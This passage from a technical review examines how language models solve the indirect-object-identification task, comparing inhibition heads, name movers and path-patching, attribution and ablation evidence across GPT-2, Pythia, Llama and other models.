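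Franco and colleagues created 3,000 IOI prompts, divided equally between the two name orders (ABBA and BABA) and among 15 wordings, and traced those that the model answered correctly. They grouped the resulting circuits by how many signals they shared. The circuits of GPT-2 small fell into two groups by name order, with no clear division by wording.

Pythia-160M showed the opposite pattern, with circuits grouped by wording rather than name order. For example, the circuit for the sentence about commuting "to" a station had an extra step, perhaps because the model had to distinguish that "to" from the one at the end. Gemma-2-2B fitted neither pattern.

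The groups became clearer when the comparison included the connections between components, and clearer still when it included the directions of the signals. Much of the difference between prompts therefore lies in the signals components send each other rather than in which components take part.

Franco and colleagues compared the most typical ABBA circuit with the most typical BABA circuit in GPT-2 small. Head 5.9 received almost the same signals in both. But the signals entering the query of name mover 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity across the two circuits, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

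The BABA circuit came from the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes the matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match.

In the ABBA prompt, the indirect object, Justin, comes before Daniel, so the model can't identify the name by looking for a second item. The labels for this prompt are more general, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for the two orders, although both pass through head 9.9.

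Franco and colleagues still describe head 8.6 as suppressing "Jack", but the signal they traced raises the score of "Kelly". This result agrees with the sparse autoencoder study, which split the activations differently, and is further evidence that inhibition heads do more than turn attention away from the repeated name.

The evidence for two separate mechanisms is weaker. Merullo and colleagues found that an inhibition head's position signal is roughly a single number, positive for one name order and negative for the other. If one sign raises the second name's score and the other lowers it, the signals entering head 9.9 should be opposed even if both orders use the same mechanism. But a change of sign can't explain everything, because the similarity between the two circuits on the key side was close to zero rather than negative. The comparison also rests on only one typical circuit for each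 order.

The two circuits share another signal, which identifies names in general. In both, MLPs 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 mark the indirect object as a proper noun, and a matching signal at "to" makes the name movers attend more to the indirect object. Like the first signal in the invented example, this one should attract attention to either name. Since MLPs 7 and 8 contribute to it, the keys continue to gain relevant information well after the first layers.

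Franco and colleagues found a similar mix of shared heads and differing signals across languages. They traced mGPT, a multilingual model, on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Most of the same components were active in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so some signals were specific to a language. Circuits also differed more between languages that were less closely related (a correlation of 0.88 with genetic distance) or had less similar syntax (0.83). But four languages give only six pairs, too few to establish a general pattern.

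### Ranking what enters a name mover's query

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also work from a single run of the model, but without removing anything. They fix the attention weights and MLP activations at their values on the prompt, which turns the model into a graph of linear connections. They then pass credit for the output backward through the graph.

When credit reaches a head, the method first divides it among the source tokens according to what each contributed to the head's output. It then splits each token's share equally among the query, the key and the value. Within each of these, every earlier component gets credit in proportion to its contribution.

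The same procedure can start from a head instead of the output, to rank that head's inputs. Chen and colleagues did this on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked head in each group named by Wang and colleagues, leaving out heads in layer 0.

| Receiving heads | Input | Sending heads | Median rank | How often they appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | Inhibition | 1 | 100% |
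| Name movers | Key | Inhibition | 10 | 48% |
| Inhibition | Value | Duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| Inhibition | Value | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | Key | Previous-token | 3 | 98% |
| Induction | Query | Duplicate-token | 1 | 100% |

The first row and the rows for the inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys agree with path patching. The second row adds evidence about the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues never patched. It supports their decision to focus on the queries, though a ranking of contributions can't show what would happen if the keys changed.

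The last row conflicts with the path patching results. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect through the induction heads' queries, but here a duplicate-token head appears in those queries in every case, with a median rank of 1. That head must be 3.0, because layer 0 is left out.

Including layer 0 changes the ranking for the name movers too. The inhibition heads fall from first to third in the queries, behind heads that no experiment has linked to the choice between the names. Chen and colleagues suspected that the layer-0 heads act like a constant bias, contributing about the same whether or not the task is present. They tested this with control prompts that contain three different names.

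Head 0.8 had 13.3% of the total credit entering the name movers through queries, keys and values on IOI prompts, and 13.6% on the controls. Inhibition head 8.6 had only 1.5% on IOI prompts, but its share fell to 0.6% on the controls. Comparing the two sets of prompts therefore distinguishes the inhibition head from head 0.8, whereas raw credit alone would wrongly favor head 0.8.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often a head appeared among the inputs. On the controls, that frequency fell by 30 to 70 percentage points for the circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6, but only by about 15 points for those in layers 7 and 8, where the inhibition heads are. This drop doesn't set the inhibition heads apart, since the frequency fell by up to 19 points for heads outside the circuit. The inhibition heads may still send the name movers a message when no name is repeated, with the change mostly in its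 content.

Tracing the credit back to the input tokens gives a further sign of inhibition. The first mention of the repeated name received 22.2% of the prompt's positive credit for predicting that name, and the second mention received 7.3%. In the control prompts, where the name in the second mention's place was not a repeat, that name received 23.9% of the positive credit for predicting itself. A name in that place thus gets much less credit for predicting itself when it is a repeat, as we would expect if the inhibition heads use the second mention to steer the model away from the name.

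### Gendered parts of an inhibition head's output

Cao and colleagues examined the same connection at a finer level by splitting each of the 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small into 6,144 pieces. They followed the pieces that were active on the prompt about Mary, John and the drink.

Their results help explain why inhibition heads attend to the second "John", which Wang and colleagues had left open. In head 8.6, one piece of the query matrix responds to prepositions, such as the final "to", and one piece of the key matrix responds to names and pronouns, more strongly when they are repeated. Deleting both pieces from the weights removed much of the head's attention from "to" to the second "John".

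If the query mainly reflects the preposition, that would help explain why path patching found no significant source for it. The comparison prompts with three unrelated names also end in "to", so patching would leave that part of the query almost unchanged.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each piece of the head's output matrix affected the logit difference. The piece with the largest effect had the label "promote female pronouns". The piece labeled "promote male pronouns" ranked sixth, and one that seemed to predict a name ranked tenth. They also found a piece that suppresses certain names.

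They next calculated how much each of these pieces contributed to the query of name mover 9.6. The last three contributed most, and the piece for female pronouns contributed little. The same three contributed most to the query of negative head 11.10. These rankings compare only the pieces of head 8.6, so they don't measure how much the head matters relative to other inputs. Head 11.10's preference for the correct name depends almost entirely on the name movers, so its direct input from head 8.6 may have little effect on that preference.

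The piece for female pronouns has the largest estimated effect but contributes little to the name mover's query, so it probably affects the answer in some other way. It could raise the logits of female names directly, but Cao and colleagues did not investigate this.

In this prompt, Mary is the only woman, so gender alone identifies the answer. The gendered pieces might be a coarse version of the token signal, but they would not help choose between Mary and Anna. None of the pieces entering the name mover's query is labeled as position, which had more than twice the weight of the name in the patching experiments. A single prompt cannot separate the token and position signals, because the name, its gender and its position all point to the same answer.

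The decomposition is also incomplete. Cao and colleagues found no piece specific to "Mary", and their calculation of how one head's output enters another's query omits layer normalization. The deletion in head 8.6 is good evidence about that head's attention, but they did not make a similar deletion on the path from its output to the name mover's query.

### Large contributions that make little difference

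A component that raises the scores of both names equally can contribute a lot to a query without affecting the choice between them. Chen and colleagues divide the query's credit according to how much each component adds to the score of the attended token, without subtracting what it adds to the others. A layer-0 head that raises the score of every name can therefore get more credit than an inhibition head that separates the names. ACC++ subtracts the average over all tokens, but a signal that favors names over other words still ranks high.

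A query-side signal also has little effect without a matching key. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this to explain why a piece of a query matrix that is strongly active on forms of "to be", such as "is" and "were", makes no difference to the model's output in some sentences.

Even a contribution that favors the right token may be unnecessary if other components favor it strongly enough. Suppose a token scores 8 points higher than its only competitor, so it gets 99.97% of the attention. If one component supplied 3 of those points, removing it would still leave the token with 99.3%. The component accounts for more than a third of the lead, but the head would copy almost the same information without it.

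This could explain the disagreement about duplicate-token head 3.0 and the induction heads' queries, though neither group tested it. On the control prompts, head 3.0's share of the credit entering the induction heads through all three inputs fell from 5.6% to 0.5%. Its contribution therefore depends on the repeated name, unlike the constant bias from the layer-0 heads. This result doesn't resolve the disagreement, however.

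## Whether other models use the same pathway

Another model uses the same pathway as GPT-2 small only if one of its heads writes a vector at the final token, and that vector makes a later head attend less to some item and copy something else. Finding a head that attends to the repeated name, or one whose removal makes the answer worse, isn't enough to show this.

### The same heads on a task about colors

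*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* looked for the pathway in GPT-2 medium. On IOI, path patching into the name movers' queries again led to inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 (an appendix gives the last as 13.14). Patching into those heads' values led to duplicate-token and induction heads, as in GPT-2 small. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the negative head, 19.1, helps with the task, because it attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score. Its query depends mostly on heads that don't feed the name movers.

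The researchers then tried a task called Colored Objects. After one solved example, the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Many of the same mover heads copy the answer in both tasks, but on Colored Objects the signal in their queries comes mainly from heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which attend to the object named in the question. Blocking these heads' attention to the question cut accuracy to 35%, about what guessing among three colors would give. Doing the same to random heads from those layers had no effect. These "content gatherer" heads increase the movers' attention to the right color, whereas the inhibition heads reduce their attention to the wrong name.

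Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 were common to both. Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much. The circuit for choosing a plausible end year for an event shared only 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit, and the circuit for naming a country's capital shared 4 of its 16.

The inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the solved example. Patching them improved the logit difference slightly. The researchers therefore forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colors.

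| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The movers' attention changed as expected from the IOI circuit. On prompts that the model had already answered correctly, their attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads might also have helped by lowering the wrong colors' scores directly, as head 12.3 does to some extent.

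The researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The experiment shows that the connection between inhibition heads and movers still works on a very different kind of prompt, but the unmodified model doesn't benefit from it there. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, so the researchers suspect that information about which object the question names arrives too late for the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13.

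The overlap between the tasks also shrinks in larger models. The tasks shared five of the ten heads with the largest direct effects in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, though several of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers on the color task. The comparison measured only direct effects on the output, so it doesn't show which heads feed the movers' queries. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from work of this kind that researchers shouldn't assume either that reuse will occur in a new setting or that it will fail.

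### Path patching in other models

In Pythia-160M, Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head, 6.6, that affects name mover 9.5. As in GPT-2 small, a single rank-one part of the inhibition head dominates the connection. Adding this part, 6.6.2, to the head at earlier stages of training strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Induction head 4.11 composes strongly with the same part through its values, which suggests the familiar chain from induction head to inhibition head to name mover. The evidence for the first link comes only from the weights.

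*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* gives broader evidence from Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its test for inhibition heads included the effect on later attention: removing a head's position signal but keeping its token signal had to shift the name movers' attention from the indirect object to the subject. The researchers then measured how much of the name movers' input these heads account for:

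importance = (effect of ablating the inhibition heads, through the name movers) / (effect of ablating all earlier heads, through the name movers)

This ratio was generally above 50%, and it stayed fairly stable during training even when individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, for example, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. The circuits differed between models, since Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger ones. All these models come from one family with the same training data, and the tests used only 70 prompts.

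In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 small with a distilled version of CPM, a Chinese model with the same architecture. Using path patching, they found similar circuits in both, including inhibition heads and name movers, although the models were trained on text in different languages. CPM chose the correct name 84.5% of the time. It had a copy suppression head in place of GPT-2's negative heads. This head used information from the duplicate-token heads to lower the repeated name's score.

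BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, used mostly the same heads for IOI in English and Chinese. The heads' activation frequencies correlated at 0.72 between IOI in the two languages, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English task about verb tenses.

These results are good evidence that models other than GPT-2 small use this pathway. But the similarity is mainly in the heads' roles, because the circuits Franco and colleagues traced on individual prompts varied differently in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

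### Small models that do without inhibition heads

The tiny models that Adhikari trained on symbolic IOI show that the task itself doesn't require this pathway. They have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or layer normalization. A model with one layer and one head gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%, but a two-head model with no more parameters solves the task.

The one-layer model cannot have a query-side signal, because the query at the last token depends only on that token and its position, which are the same in every sequence. But its second head still attends more, on average, to the correct name than to the first copy of the repeated one. With a fixed query, the ratio of attention between two names in a given order can't depend on which of them is repeated. The difference in the averages must come from the third name in the sequence, which takes a larger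 share of the softmax in some sequences than in others.

A two-layer model with one head per layer can use a query-side signal. To test this, Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the input to the second head's query, key or value.

| Input from which the first head's output was subtracted | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query | About 100% |
| Value | About 93% |
| Key | About 27% |

The paper's abstract says that the composition works mainly through queries and keys, but in this test the values matter much more than the keys. The effect through the query is also larger than a loss of information would explain, because a model without information about which name was repeated should still be right about half the time, and this one was almost always wrong. The second head clearly depends on the first through its query, but the ablation doesn't show whether the signal turns attention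 away from the repeated name.

The models saw all 60 possible sequences during training, so their perfect accuracy doesn't show that they learned a rule that would work for new names. A pretrained model, by contrast, learns to predict all kinds of text, and may solve IOI by combining heads it developed for other purposes.

### Ablations in larger models

Xu (2026) argues in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* that models of about the same size solve IOI in different ways. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu grouped each model's heads by what they attend to and ablated each group. For example, the candidate inhibition heads were the five that attended most strongly from the last token to the subject, provided they attended to it at least twice as much as to the indirect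 object. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. An answer counts as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other token.

| Ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Candidate name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Candidate inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

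Removing a different group of heads does the most harm in each model. But the size of an ablation effect is a poor guide to a head's role. GPT-2 small has backup heads, so this test would make its name movers look unimportant too. Something similar may happen in Pythia 1B, where removing the candidate name movers alone slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together with the candidate inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47.

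The result also depends on the measure. In OLMoE, removing the candidate inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. OLMoE's accuracy is low mainly because some other word often outranks both names, but it ranks the correct name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. The candidate inhibition heads therefore matter in all three models by at least one of the two measures.

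Xu's results are also compatible with the path patching in Pythia, because inhibition heads can be the main influence on the name movers' queries even if removing some other group does more damage. However, the previous-token heads seem to have a different role in Pythia 1B. In GPT-2 small they work through the induction heads, but ablating the induction heads in Pythia 1B has almost no effect.

Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on only 57% of prompts and concludes that it can't solve the task, but Wang and colleagues found 99.3% and Zhang and colleagues 99.5%. Xu chose names that are single tokens in the three larger models, and some of them may not be single tokens in GPT-2.

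Ablation can also single out heads that have little to do with choosing between names. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that eliminating 80% of a model's logit difference required removing two to five heads in three Pythia models, but one in each of three Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their key and value matrices, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training.

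None of the dominant Qwen heads fits the role of an inhibition head. In the smallest model, the dominant head is in the last layer, so no later head can read its output. In the other two, it is in the first layer, where it can't receive information about the repetition from earlier heads. That layer probably has a much more general function, since removing all its attention heads also reduced accuracy on factual questions to below 5%.

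In other models, the pathway may be spread over many heads. *Test, then Route* (2026) ranked the heads in Gemma-3-4B that carry the difference between the two names to the last token. Patching the strongest one produced only 27% of the full change in the answer, and three of the top ten had a copy score of zero. A search for one inhibition head that feeds one name mover could easily miss such a pathway.

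### What "inhibition head" can mean

The name "inhibition head" adds to the confusion. Mueller and colleagues say that the inhibition heads of GPT-2 small make the subject a less likely output and also send other components information about which name to avoid. Both descriptions fit those heads, but the first also fits a head that suppresses the subject only through its own output.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, use the name "S-Inhibitor" for this kind of output-side suppression. They searched for a small circuit in Llama-3.2-1B by replacing the outputs of as many components as possible with their outputs on altered prompts, and kept 58 of the model's 512 attention heads. They labeled a head an S-Inhibitor if it attended to the repeated subject and seemed to lower the subject's logit directly, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2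 medium. Their example, head 15.8, is in the final layer, so it can't steer a name mover.

Even the direct suppression is uncertain. Haider and colleagues score each head by its contribution to the indirect object's logit minus its contribution to the subject's. A head that lowered only the subject's logit would have a positive score, but they give the suppression label to heads with negative scores. Either the definition or the label appears to be reversed.

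They consider the roles in Llama similar to those in GPT-2 small, but acknowledge that their method doesn't show which components exchange information. The method can also leave out known parts of the pathway. The circuit it found in GPT-2 small has no attention heads in layer 8, where inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 are, yet it ranks the correct name higher 95.8% of the time. A search for the smallest circuit that gives the right answer may therefore discard heads that the full model uses.

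The Llama circuit contains heads in layers 8 to 11 that could pass information to later heads that copy the correct name, such as 14.15. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to patch the paths from these heads into the later heads' queries and measure the change in attention.
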